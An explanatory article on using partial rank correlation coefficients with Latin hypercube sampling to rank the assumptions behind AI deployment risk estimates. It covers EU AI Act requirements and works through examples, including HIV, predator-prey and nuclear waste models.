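# Partial rank correlation for finding which assumptions drive an AI deployment risk estimate

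## What is a deployment risk estimate, and when does an assumption dominate it?

A deployment risk estimate is an estimate of the harm an AI model could do once released, such as the expected financial loss per year or the probability of a major attack. Nobody can measure this harm before release, so analysts calculate the estimate from other quantities, including the AI model's results on safety tests, the number of people who would try to misuse it and the damage each success would do. They know most of these inputs only roughly. Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input affects the estimate. Epidemiologists and engineers use one such method, the partial rank correlation coefficient (PRCC), to rank inputs by how consistently the result rises or falls with each, after correcting for the others.

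European law has created a demand for such estimates. The EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including large cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Code is voluntary, and its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under its safety chapter, reproduced in full on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, signatories must model each systemic risk by specifying the pathways through which it could materialise, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. They may then proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty.

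Both the modelling and the estimation must use methods that are at least "state of the art". The chapter's glossary defines that phrase as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology", without naming a method. A signatory may even give its estimate as a single word, such as "moderate". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on what the state of the art is. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, one result is that providers' biological risk evaluations are hard to compare, because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Enforcement has nevertheless begun. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office gained its powers over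 these providers on 2 August 2026 and sent out its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

### The risk model

The calculation behind an estimate is called a risk model, which is separate from the AI model under assessment. It is a function, *Y* = *f*(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ), that calculates the harm, *Y*, from a list of inputs. The approach comes from nuclear engineering. In the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, analysts for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them into an overall figure.

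For deliberate misuse of an AI model, the simplest useful form is a product:

annual harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

Published risk models are more detailed. The cyberattack models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) have four factors, because they split the attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attacks each one launches. They also break the probability of success into the steps an attacker must complete. If there are five steps and each succeeds 46% of the time, given success in the steps before, the overall chance of success is about 2%. Analysts following *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also estimate a baseline, the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI, and attribute only the increase over that baseline to the AI model.

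*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, not its output. A score on a hacking benchmark does not measure harm or likelihood, and it does not show how many people would attack or whom they would target.

Suppose people attempt some kind of fraud 200 times a year. All of these attempts would fail without the AI model, but 2% succeed with it, and each success costs victims $5 million. The risk estimate is then 200 × 0.02 × $5 million, or $20 million a year.

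### Chance, ignorance and simulation

Two things could make that $20 million wrong, and one is luck. Even if all three inputs were exactly right, the number of successes would vary from year to year, and more research would not reduce that variation. About 96% of years would bring between one and eight successes, and roughly one year in 57 would bring none.

The other kind of uncertainty is lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty. The probability of success has a true value, but the analyst may know only that it lies between 1% and 5%. Research does help here. Touzet and colleagues expect this kind of uncertainty to remain marked for advanced AI, because historical data are scarce and developers train these systems without a blueprint of their internal logic. A sensitivity analysis of a deployment estimate is mainly about lack of knowledge, so the output is usually an *expected* annual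 harm, which averages out the luck. Simulating the luck as well adds scatter that none of the inputs explain, which weakens every input's correlation with the output.

Suppose the analyst can give only ranges: 100 to 300 attempts, a success probability of 1% to 5%, and $1 million to $40 million per success. Monte Carlo simulation draws a value for each input at random from its distribution, runs the risk model on those values, records the harm, and repeats this thousands of times. The recorded harms form a distribution from which the analyst can read a median, a mean or a 95th percentile. If each input is equally likely to fall in any doubling within its range, the median here is about $24 million and the mean about $48 million. The mean is more than twice the figure from the single best guesses because a few draws combine high values and produce very large losses.

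The simulation also produces a table of inputs and outputs, which can be used to rank the inputs. Five draws are enough to show how.

| Draw | Attempts | Probability of success | Harm per success ($m) | Annual harm ($m) | Rank of annual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 2% | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 200 | 4% | 3 | 24 | 2 |
| C | 150 | 3% | 8 | 36 | 3 |
| D | 300 | 5% | 20 | 300 | 5 |
| E | 100 | 1% | 40 | 40 | 4 |

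Ordinary correlation (Pearson's *r*) measures how closely two columns follow a straight line. It runs from −1 (a perfect falling line) to +1 (a perfect rising line). In this table, the correlation between harm per success and annual harm is only 0.27, even though annual harm rises at almost every step down the list. It is this low because Draw D's $300 million is so far from the other values that it dominates the calculation.

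Rank correlation (Spearman's *ρ*) avoids this by replacing each value with its rank (1st, 2nd, 3rd and so on) before correlating. With no ties, the formula is *ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of draws and *d* is the difference between the two ranks in each draw. For harm per success, the differences are 0, 0, 0, −1 and 1, so *ρ* = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. *A Review of Techniques for Parameter Sensitivity Analysis of Environmental Models* (Hamby, 1994) describes this as a change from measuring linearity to measuring monotonicity, which is whether the output keeps moving in one direction as the input increases. However, ranks hold no information about size, so draw D would have the same rank if its harm were $3 billion.

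The same formula gives 0.3 for the probability of success and exactly 0 for the number of attempts. That zero is misleading, because more attempts always mean more harm in this risk model. In these five draws, high numbers of attempts tended to coincide with low harm per success, and the two effects cancelled out. Such a coincidence would be unlikely with thousands of draws. The PRCC accounts for it by removing the linear effect of the other ranked inputs before computing the correlation.

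### One input at a time, or all together

Many analysts skip the simulation and use a simpler method. They move one input at a time to each end of its range, keep the others at their best guesses, and note how the output changes. In the fraud example, varying the number of attempts moves the estimate between $10 million and $30 million, varying the probability of success moves it between $10 million and $50 million, and varying the harm per success moves it between $4 million and $160 million.

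*Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) lists two advantages of this one-at-a-time method. A complicated model is less likely to break down when its inputs stay close to values where it is known to work, and if the output changes, the one input that moved must be the cause. But the result holds only around the chosen starting point, which is why Hamby and others call such an analysis local. With all three inputs at the top of their ranges, the annual harm is $600 million, but the one-at-a-time method never gives a figure above $160 million because no run has two high inputs at once.

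Varying one input at a time misses a larger share of the possible input combinations as the number of inputs grows. These combinations form a box with one dimension per input. The one-at-a-time runs lie on a cross through its centre, and the cross fits inside the largest ball the box can hold. With three inputs, that ball fills about half of the box. With ten, it fills 0.25%, according to *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a study of a battery model. The runs cover even less than this, because the cross is only a small part of the ball.

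Global sensitivity analysis aims to allocate the uncertainty in the output to the inputs across the entire input space (*A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, 2025). Global methods usually vary all inputs together, as Monte Carlo simulation does, though a few change one input per run and repeat this from many starting points. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017), a systematic review of published practice, recommends global methods, ranging from inspecting scatterplots of simulated inputs against outputs to regression on the simulated data. Rank correlations computed on a Monte Carlo sample are also global methods.

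A histogram of possible harms from a Monte Carlo simulation shows how uncertain the risk estimate is, but not which input is responsible. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), a review of a method for valuing investments, found several papers that stopped at the Monte Carlo output, and it does not count them as global sensitivity analyses. Comparing a few hand-picked scenarios, such as an optimistic, a central and a pessimistic case, has much the same problem, because several inputs change between scenarios and nobody can tell which of them moved the result.

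### Three meanings of "dominates"

People who say that one assumption dominates an estimate may mean any of three things, and the fraud example gives a different answer for each.

Saying that an assumption dominates may mean that the output responds steeply to it. The usual measure is the percentage change in the output for a 1% change in the input, which Hamby writes as the slope ∂*Y*/∂*X* multiplied by *X*/*Y* to remove the units. In a plain product, this equals 1 for every factor, so none dominates by this measure. Raising the attempts, the probability or the harm per success by 1% raises the annual harm by 1%. In less uniform risk models, the measure does differ between inputs. For example, if the analyst used one shared success rate for all five steps of an attack, a 1% rise in that rate would raise the annual harm by about 5%.

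Or they may mean that uncertainty about the input causes most of the spread in the output. Hamby's review calls such inputs "important" and steep ones "sensitive". An important input must be sensitive, since otherwise its uncertainty would not reach the output, but a sensitive input may be unimportant because the analyst knows its value precisely. For outputs that are products of their inputs, Hamby describes an index from Hoffman and Gardner that divides the variance of an input's logarithm by the variance of the output's logarithm. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the shares add up to 100% if the inputs are independent. With the ranges above, harm per success accounts for about 78% of the spread, the probability of success for 15% and the attempts for 7%. These shares differ only because the ranges have different widths, which someone chose. An expert who gave too narrow a range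 out of overconfidence would lower an input's share without knowing any more about it.

In the last sense, an input dominates if learning its value would change what the developer does. The measure for this is the expected value of partial perfect information, which is the average gain from choosing after learning one input exactly, compared with choosing now. *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (2021) traces it to Felli and Hazen, who proposed it for medical decisions. Suppose that deployment is worth $100 million a year and that the developer deploys if this exceeds the expected harm. The expected harm is $48 million, so the developer deploys. If the harm per success turned out to be above about $22 million, the expected harm would pass $100 million and the developer would hold back. The chance of that is about 16%, and averaged over all the possible answers, knowing the harm per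 success is worth some $5.9 million a year. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) explains that this is the most a study of the question could be worth, since a real study gives imperfect information. Learning either of the other inputs exactly would be worth nothing, because neither can bring the expected harm to $100 million on its own.

If deployment is worth $200 million instead, harm per success still causes 78% of the spread, but learning it has no value. Even at $40 million per success, the expected harm is only about $181 million, so the developer deploys regardless. Nothing in the risk model has changed. Learning all three inputs at once could still reverse the decision, because the worst combination causes $600 million in harm. The value of learning several inputs together can exceed the sum of their separate values, which are all zero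 here.

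## How is a partial rank correlation coefficient calculated?

To calculate a PRCC, the analyst gives each uncertain input a distribution, samples sets of input values, and runs the risk model on each set. The analyst then replaces all inputs and outputs with their ranks and uses linear regression to remove the effect of the other ranked inputs from both the input of interest and the output. The PRCC is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of residuals.

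In *A methodology for performing global uncertainty and sensitivity analysis in systems biology*, Marino, Hogue and colleagues (2008) describe this procedure for models of infection and immunity. The Kirschner Lab at the University of Michigan, where they worked, publishes R and MATLAB code for the procedure and two sets of corrections to the article.

### Choosing the distributions

Marino and colleagues suggest a uniform distribution when an analyst knows only that an input lies within a wide range, and a normal distribution when some value is more likely than the rest. If the range covers several orders of magnitude, they advise sampling on a logarithmic scale, because uniform draws would rarely produce small values. For the harm per success in the fraud model, half of the draws fall below $6.3 million on a logarithmic scale, compared with only 14% under a uniform distribution.

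The choice of input distributions can change the ranking. Marino and colleagues varied eight inputs of a model of HIV infection. With uniform distributions, the three most important were the number of viruses released by each infected cell, the rate at which dormant infected cells become active, and the death rate of free virus. When they sampled the same ranges on a logarithmic scale, without changing the model's equations, only the number of viruses released stayed in the top three. A table of PRCCs therefore means little without the input distributions.

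### Latin hypercube sampling

Ordinary random sampling leaves parts of an input's distribution unsampled. If an analyst divides the distribution into 100 slices of equal probability and draws 100 values independently, about 37 of the slices will contain no value. Latin hypercube sampling prevents this by drawing exactly one value from each slice.

For *N* runs, the analyst cuts each input's distribution into *N* slices of equal probability and draws one random value inside each. With four runs, the slices for the number of attempts in the fraud model are 100–132, 132–173, 173–228 and 228–300. The analyst then shuffles each input's values separately and lines up the columns, so that each row is one run. In symbols, the value of input *j* in run *i* is

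*x*ᵢⱼ = *F*ⱼ⁻¹((πⱼ(*i*) − *u*ᵢⱼ) / *N*)

where πⱼ is a random ordering of the numbers 1 to *N*, *u*ᵢⱼ is a random number between 0 and 1, and *F*ⱼ⁻¹ converts a probability into the value that the input stays below with that probability.

The guarantee applies to each input separately, not to combinations of inputs. With three inputs and 100 runs, the slices divide the input space into a million cells, and the runs fall in 100 of them.

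Latin hypercube sampling comes from research on nuclear reactor safety. McKay, Beckman and Conover (2000), in *A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables*, a reprint of their 1979 article, tested it on a program with four uncertain inputs, such as the pipe's roughness, that simulated the fall in pressure after a water-filled pipe bursts. They estimated the average pressure from 16 random runs, from 16 runs that covered every combination of the high and low halves of the inputs' ranges, and from a Latin hypercube sample of 16. Over 50 repetitions, the Latin hypercube estimates had a standard deviation about a quarter of that from random sampling. Random sampling would have needed around 16 times as many runs to match them, since its error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs.

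McKay and colleagues also proved that, if the output is monotonic in every input, a Latin hypercube sample estimates the mean at least as precisely as a random sample of the same size. But both findings are about averages of the output, not rank correlations.

The gain from Latin hypercube sampling matters mainly when each model run is slow. Helton and Davis (2002), in *Latin Hypercube Sampling and the Propagation of Uncertainty*, see little reason to use it for a model that runs quickly. The fraud model only multiplies three numbers, so 100,000 ordinary random draws would work just as well.

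Shuffling the columns can leave accidental correlations between inputs. In a sample of eight runs, it would not be unusual for two unrelated inputs to have a rank correlation of 0.4 by chance. Helton and Davis describe a technique by Iman and Conover that rearranges the values within each column to bring these correlations close to zero, or to a chosen level if the two inputs are actually related. The slices are unaffected because each column keeps the same values.

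### Running the model and ranking the results

The risk model turns each row of the sample into one output. If the model also simulates chance events, the same row gives a different output each time. Running each row several times and averaging the outputs reduces this scatter. *Harnessing the Heterogeneity of T Cell Differentiation Fate*, which simulated individual immune cells, ran each set of inputs five times for this reason.

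The analyst next ranks the values in every column, including the output. Tied values each get the average of the ranks they would have occupied, so two runs tied for 3rd and 4th place both get 3.5. The shortcut formula for Spearman's *ρ* is not exact when there are ties, so software applies the ordinary correlation formula to the ranks instead.

A few ties do no harm, but an input with only a few possible values produces many. Marino and colleagues warn that this gives poor correlations whenever an input takes whole-number values and has fewer possible values than there are runs. They worked around this by holding such inputs fixed. A yes-or-no input, such as whether attackers can get around a safeguard, is an extreme case. If 500 of 1,000 runs have "no" and 500 have "yes", the input has only two ranks, 250.5 and 750.5. Its rank correlation with the output cannot exceed 0.87, even if every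 "yes" run causes more harm than every "no" run.

### Removing the other inputs

Suppose there are *k* inputs and the analyst wants the PRCC of input *j*. Two linear regressions use the ranks of all the *other* inputs as predictors. One predicts the rank of input *j* and the other predicts the rank of the output:

*r̂*ⱼ = *c*₀ + Σ *c*ₘ*r*ₘ and *r̂*ᵧ = *b*₀ + Σ *b*ₘ*r*ₘ, with both sums over every input *m* except *j*

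The residuals are the actual ranks minus the predicted ones, *r*ⱼ − *r̂*ⱼ and *r*ᵧ − *r̂*ᵧ. The PRCC is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of residuals. The ranking comes before the regressions, and the residuals are not ranked again. OpenTURNS's *Uncertainty ranking*, a documentation page for a statistics library, describes the same procedure by defining the partial correlation for raw values and then applying it to ranks.

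A model with two inputs is small enough to work by hand. Let *x*₁ be the number of attempts per year, *x*₂ the expected loss per attempt in thousands of dollars, and *y* = *x*₁*x*₂ the expected annual harm. The table shows eight runs in increasing order of *x*₁, so the rank of *x*₁ is the run number. Each value of *x*₂ equals its rank. The last two columns show the residuals from regressing the ranks of *x*₁ and *y* on the rank of *x*₂.

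| Run (rank of *x*₁) | *x*₁ | *x*₂ (also its rank) | *y* | Rank of *y* | Residual of *x*₁ | Residual of *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | −3.57 | −2.77 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | −2.14 | −2.13 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 28 | 4 | −1.86 | −1.87 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 32 | 5 | −0.43 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 16 | 1 | 16 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 32 | 8 | 256 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 64 | 3 | 192 | 6 | 2.71 | 2.32 |
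| 8 | 128 | 6 | 768 | 8 | 3.29 | 2.68 |

The sums of squared rank differences are 72 for *x*₁ and *x*₂, 10 for *x*₁ and *y*, and 38 for *x*₂ and *y*. With eight runs, *ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/504, which gives

*r*₁₂ = 0.14, *r*₁ᵧ = 0.88 and *r*₂ᵧ = 0.55.

To find the PRCC of *x*₁, the analyst regresses the ranks of *x*₁ and *y* separately on the rank of *x*₂. The fitted lines are 3.857 + 0.143*r*₂ for *x*₁ and 2.036 + 0.548*r*₂ for *y*. In run 3, *x*₂ has rank 7, so the predicted ranks are 4.86 for *x*₁ and 5.87 for *y*. The actual ranks are 3 and 4, which leaves residuals of −1.86 and −1.87. Attempts and harm were both lower than expected given the high loss per attempt in that run, and by nearly the same amount. The two residuals are about this close in most runs, and their correlation across all runs, which is the PRCC, is 0.97.

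With only two inputs, a formula gives the same answer without any regression:

PRCC₁ = (*r*₁ᵧ − *r*₁₂*r*₂ᵧ) / √((1 − *r*₁₂²)(1 − *r*₂ᵧ²)) = 0.803 / 0.828 = 0.97

Swapping the two inputs gives the coefficient for *x*₂:

PRCC₂ = (*r*₂ᵧ − *r*₁₂*r*₁ᵧ) / √((1 − *r*₁₂²)(1 − *r*₁ᵧ²)) = 0.422 / 0.468 = 0.90

The change for *x*₂, from 0.55 to 0.90, is much the larger of the two and combines two opposing corrections. Runs with high *x*₁ were slightly more likely to have high *x*₂, so the 0.55 includes some of the effect of *x*₁ on harm. Subtracting 0.14 × 0.88 removes this and lowers the figure to 0.42. Dividing by the denominator then raises it to 0.90. Most of the variation in the ranks of *y* comes from *x*₁, which obscures the effect of *x*₂. Run 7, for example, has the third-lowest loss per attempt but the third-highest harm, because it has 64 attempts. After the regression removes what *x*₁ predicts,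 *x*₂ accounts for most of the remaining variation.

A PRCC of 0.90 therefore describes how consistently the harm rises with *x*₂ after adjusting for *x*₁, not how much of the harm's uncertainty is due to *x*₂. Neither coefficient reaches 1, even though *y* is a product with no random error, because the regressions remove only a straight-line effect and the rank of a product is not a weighted sum of its factors' ranks.

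Marino and colleagues show the same progression in a full-size example. They ran a predator-prey model 1,000 times with four uncertain inputs and compared the predators' death rate with the number of prey on day nine. The ordinary correlation was −0.52, the rank correlation −0.65 and the PRCC −0.73. The minus sign means the number of prey tended to fall as the predators' death rate rose.

### More than two inputs

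The procedure takes 2*k* regressions for *k* inputs. *Age Group Sensitivity Analysis in Age Stratified Epidemic Models* (Vizi, Korir and colleagues, 2025) varied the amount of contact between every pair of 16 age groups, so it had 136 inputs and needed 272 regressions for each output.

A single matrix inversion gives the same coefficients. Let *C* be the table of rank correlations among all the inputs and the output, and let *P* = *C*⁻¹ be its inverse, which exists as long as no ranked column is an exact linear combination of the others. Then

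PRCCⱼ = −*P*ⱼᵧ / √(*P*ⱼⱼ*P*ᵧᵧ)

In the eight-run example, *P*₁₁ = 16.9, *P*₂₂ = 5.4, *P*ᵧᵧ = 23.6, *P*₁ᵧ = −19.4 and *P*₂ᵧ = −10.2. The formula gives 19.4/√(16.9 × 23.6) = 0.97 for *x*₁ and 10.2/√(5.4 × 23.6) = 0.90 for *x*₂. The output's entry, *P*ᵧᵧ, also gives the share of variance in the output's ranks that all the ranked inputs explain together, which is 1 − 1/*P*ᵧᵧ, or 96% here.

The same formula corrects the misleading rank correlation of zero in the fraud model. Applying it to the five draws and their three inputs gives a PRCC of 0.83 for the number of attempts.

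### What the significance test tests

Five draws are very few, and the 0.83 could itself be an accident. The usual check converts a coefficient *r* into a *t* statistic:

*t* = *r*√((*n* − 2 − *p*) / (1 − *r*²))

Here *n* is the number of runs and *p* is the number of inputs the analyst controlled for, which is one less than the total number of inputs. If the true coefficient is zero, the result follows Student's *t* distribution with *n* − 2 − *p* degrees of freedom. Software uses this distribution to convert the result into a p-value (unrelated to the *p* in the formula), which is the probability of getting a coefficient at least this far from zero when the true one is zero.

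The eight runs leave 8 − 2 − 1 = 5 degrees of freedom. The *t* values are about 8.8 for *x*₁ and 4.6 for *x*₂, with p-values of 0.0003 and 0.006. The five fraud draws leave only one degree of freedom, and the p-value for the number of attempts is 0.38, so those draws do not establish that attempts matter.

These p-values are approximate. Marino and colleagues note that the formula is exact only for linear partial correlation between normally distributed quantities, and otherwise holds for large samples. The example's eight ranked runs meet neither condition. Published versions of the formula also differ slightly. Vizi and colleagues subtract the total number of inputs instead of *p*, which gives one fewer degree of freedom. The difference is negligible with their 10,000 runs, but it would leave the eight-run example with 4 degrees of freedom instead of 5.

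Even a weak association can have a small p-value if the sample is large enough. In the predator-prey model, Marino and colleagues gave the prey's growth rate a very narrow distribution, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so that it should hardly affect the output. Its PRCC was only about 0.09 in magnitude, but with 1,000 runs the p-value was below 0.004.

The table below shows how the test depends on the number of runs for a risk model with ten inputs. The middle column gives the smallest coefficient that would be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level. The last column gives the test result for a coefficient of 0.05 at each number of runs.

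| Runs | Smallest significant PRCC | p-value for a PRCC of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.0000006 |

The input is as important in the first row as in the last. In a clinical trial, a larger sample means recruiting more patients, but an analyst with a fast risk model only has to run it more times. Testing for no effect is also slightly odd here, because the analyst wrote the formula and usually knows that each input has some effect. A large p-value doesn't prove that an input is irrelevant either, since the sample may be too small or the output may rise and then fall as the input increases.

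P-values therefore make poor weights. To combine the coefficients for each age group, Vizi and colleagues weight each one by 1 minus its p-value, which they treat as a measure of its reliability. But a p-value is not the probability that a coefficient is wrong, and with 10,000 runs even a coefficient of 0.02 gets a weight of about 0.95.

Testing many inputs can also produce false positives. Vizi and colleagues count p-values above 0.1 as insignificant. If none of their 136 inputs had any effect, around 14 would still have p-values below 0.1 by chance. Marino and colleagues recommend correcting for multiple tests when there are many.

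Analysts often care more about whether one input ranks above another, and Marino and colleagues also give a test for this. It transforms each coefficient to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)) and divides the difference by √(1/(*n*₁ − 3 − *p*₁) + 1/(*n*₂ − 3 − *p*₂)). For the eight runs, the transformed values are 2.08 and 1.48, and they differ by 0.86 standard errors, well short of the 1.96 needed at the 5% level. The runs are therefore enough to detect both inputs but not to rank *x*₁ above *x*₂. If the coefficients stayed the same, separating them would take about 25 runs. That figure is rough because the formula assumes the coefficients come from independent samples, whereas here both come from the same runs.

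### How many runs are enough?

According to Marino and colleagues, no exact rule gives the right sample size in advance. They put the minimum for a Latin hypercube sample at *k* + 1 runs for *k* inputs and advise using many more. That minimum is useless for the PRCC because it leaves no degrees of freedom, so every coefficient is exactly 1 or −1 whatever the risk model does. Vizi and colleagues cite a slightly higher minimum of 4/3 times the number of inputs, as does *Modeling the burden of long COVID in California with quality adjusted life-years*. For ten inputs this means 14 runs, at which a coefficient must exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. Both studies used far more runs than the minimum, with 1,000 in the long COVID model.

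A better approach is to increase the number of runs until the ranking settles. For the HIV model, Marino and colleagues tried samples of 100, 200, 300, 400, 500 and 1,000 and compared each ranking with the next. Their measure of agreement gives more weight to the top-ranked inputs. An input ranked *i*th out of *k* gets a score of 1/*i* + 1/(*i* + 1) + … + 1/*k*, and the agreement between two rankings is the correlation between their scores. With three inputs, the scores are 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33. Swapping the top two lowers agreement from 1 to 0.14, while swapping the bottom two lowers it only to 0.79. An ordinary rank correlation would be 0.5 in both cases. By this measure, 200 runs were enough for the HIV model, though Marino and colleagues caution that with so few inputs the measure indicates only a trend.

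An analyst can also add a dummy input, which is sampled and ranked like any other but does not appear in the risk model. Its true coefficient is zero, so any other value is noise. In the predator and prey model, the dummy's PRCC was 0.04 with 1,000 runs. The PRCC for the predators' reproduction rate, another input with a deliberately narrow distribution, was also 0.04, so those runs gave no evidence that it affected the number of prey. A single dummy's coefficient may happen to be unusually close to zero, so several dummies give a better idea of how large a coefficient can be by chance. They require no extra runs of the risk model if the analyst includes them from the start.

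The most direct check is to repeat the analysis with new samples. Helton and Davis describe a procedure, also due to Iman, in which the analyst draws several Latin hypercube samples with different random seeds, calculates the same statistic from each, and uses the spread to form a confidence interval. The runs within a Latin hypercube sample are not independent, so this procedure avoids relying on a formula that assumes they are. Suppose three samples give an input PRCCs of 0.52, 0.58 and 0.61. The mean is 0.57 and its standard error is 0.026. With three samples, the *t* distribution has two degrees of freedom and the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30, so the interval runs from 0.46 to 0.68. With ten samples, the multiplier would be 2.26.

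Helton and Davis illustrate this with the 1996 safety assessment of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository for radioactive waste in New Mexico. The assessment had 57 uncertain inputs and used three samples of 100 runs each. The analysts could compare the three sets of results to see how stable they were, and pool all 300 runs for the sensitivity analysis.

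## How has the method been used in epidemiology and engineering?

Nuclear engineers developed the method for computer models that were too slow to run more than a few dozen times. Epidemiologists adopted it in the 1990s, when models of HIV had become too complex to understand from their equations alone, and they now use it to compare ways of controlling a disease. Both fields can sometimes check a ranking against measurements or the mathematics of the model, which is harder for AI risk.

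### From nuclear waste to HIV

In 1980, Ronald Iman and W. J. Conover, one of the three inventors of Latin hypercube sampling, published an article on sensitivity analysis with small samples. Iman worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which built risk models for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. There, he and Helton tested Latin hypercube sampling against two other approaches in *A Comparison of Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis Techniques for Computer Models* (1985). One fits a simple equation to a designed set of runs and analyses that equation instead of the model. The other calculates the output's slopes around a chosen starting point.

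One of Iman and Helton's test models, Pathways, calculates how radium-226 from buried waste would build up in the soil and water around a hypothetical lake. It had 20 uncertain inputs, such as the flow of a river and the rate of soil erosion. Fitting the simple equation took 128 runs, while the Latin hypercube sample took 50. Iman and Helton ranked the inputs by PRCC, among other measures, and judged Latin hypercube sampling with regression the best technique overall. It was also the only technique they applied to all three test models. The inputs to a model of airborne particles were too complicated for the designed runs, and feedbacks in a model of dissolving underground salt made the slopes hard to calculate.

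The rule of thumb of at least 4/3 runs per input also appears in this work. Iman and Helton based it on their experience with models that needed a lot of computation, and suggested two to five runs per input for models that needed little. Even five runs per input would be only 100 runs for Pathways, far fewer than epidemiologists use today.

In *Sensitivity and Uncertainty Analysis of Complex Models of Disease Transmission*, Blower and Dowlatabadi (1994) applied Latin hypercube sampling and the PRCC to a model of HIV transmission. They argued that disease models have much in common with the risk assessment models for which engineers had designed these methods. They also described the methods as new to deterministic disease models (those without chance events), although a 1991 model of HIV in New York City had already used the PRCC.

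The New York model had thirty uncertain inputs, of which twenty described biology and behaviour and ten were the starting sizes of population groups. Its forecasts of AIDS cases had extremely wide confidence intervals, but the ranking showed that only a few inputs contributed significantly to this uncertainty. Researchers would need accurate values for those few inputs before they could make precise long-term forecasts.

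Modellers have also used low coefficients to defend their assumptions. *Modelling HIV/AIDS Epidemic among Men Who Have Sex with Men in China* analysed the basic reproduction number, *R*₀, which is the average number of people one infected person would infect if everyone else were susceptible. In an analysis with 4,000 samples, four inputs had little effect on *R*₀, and the modellers concluded that their assumptions about those inputs were justified. That conclusion is too strong, because an input with a low PRCC can still have been given the wrong value. A low PRCC means, at most, that an error within the sampled range would make little consistent difference to that output.

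### Comparing the PRCC with a variance-based method

Marino and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, testing the PRCC against the extended Fourier amplitude sensitivity test (eFAST), which estimates each input's share of the output's variance without assuming monotonicity. The analyst varies one input in a regular wave across the runs, at a different frequency from the others, and measures how much of the output's variance occurs at that frequency and its multiples. Each input needs its own set of runs, so eFAST takes a lot of computation.

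PRCC and eFAST largely agreed on the model of HIV infection inside the body, ranking the same three inputs highest but in a different order. The model's mathematics provides a further check on the PRCC ranking. Infection persists only if each infected cell releases more than a critical number of viruses, and that critical number depends on four of the other inputs. With uniform input distributions, PRCC ranked these five highest of the eight inputs. For PRCC, 200 runs were enough, while for eFAST Marino and colleagues chose 257 runs per input, repeated five times, for a total of more than 10,000.

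In a model of bacterial infection with delayed immune responses, both methods also identified the same two leading inputs, the bacteria's growth rate and the rate at which the innate immune response kills them.

In the predator-prey model, PRCC and eFAST disagreed about how much the predators' death rate affected the number of predators on day nine. The PRCC was only −0.06 and not statistically significant, although the death rate had a strong PRCC with the number of *prey* on the same day. An analyst using only PRCC would have dismissed the death rate, but eFAST ranked it as the most important input. A scatterplot showed that the number of predators both rose and fell as their death rate increased, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the PRCC.

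The two methods also disagreed on a larger model of tuberculosis, which had 17 equations. Marino and colleagues varied 12 of its 90 parameters. For the number of mature dendritic cells (a type of immune cell) in the lymph node after 500 days, the leading input was the rate at which these cells mature and migrate from the lung under one method, and the fraction of precursor T cells that leave the lymph node for the blood under the other. Each input was significant under only one of the methods, and the model was too complex for a mathematical solution to show which was right.

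In the tuberculosis model, the methods' rankings differed at the top, which is a problem for a common defence of sensitivity rankings. Hamby argues that although different methods give slightly different orders, disagreement among the less important inputs has no practical consequence, because what matters is which inputs consistently appear near the top.

The ranking in that model also depended on when Marino and colleagues measured the output. The rate at which bacteria infect resting macrophages, another type of immune cell, had a PRCC close to −1 with the number of bacteria outside cells just after infection. Later, the coefficient became strongly positive, a reversal that a single coefficient for the whole infection would have hidden. The sign changed because macrophages at first remove bacteria by absorbing them, but the bacteria then multiply inside and escape when the cells burst.

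The difference in required computation was largest for a simulation of individual immune cells surrounding tuberculosis bacteria in the lung. Chance events affect this model, so Marino and colleagues ran 100 sets of inputs three times each and averaged the results. With these 300 runs, they found two significant inputs that they had missed when they ran 300 different sets once each. The eFAST analysis took 53,456 runs and identified eight of the nine inputs found with PRCC.

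That figure is above the minimum for eFAST because it includes repeat runs, which improve accuracy by averaging out chance. Before averaging, eFAST attributed 24% of the variance to a dummy input, counting both the input's own effect and its interactions. Averaging cut this by more than half but did not eliminate it.

Marino and colleagues recommend using both methods when there is enough computing power, because they give different information. The PRCC shows which way the output moves with an input, which helps in choosing what to change to control an infection. The variance shares show where better measurements would make the predictions more precise. Poonia and Chakrabarty (2025) calculate both PRCCs and Sobol indices in *Strategic Control of Drug-Resistant HIV*.

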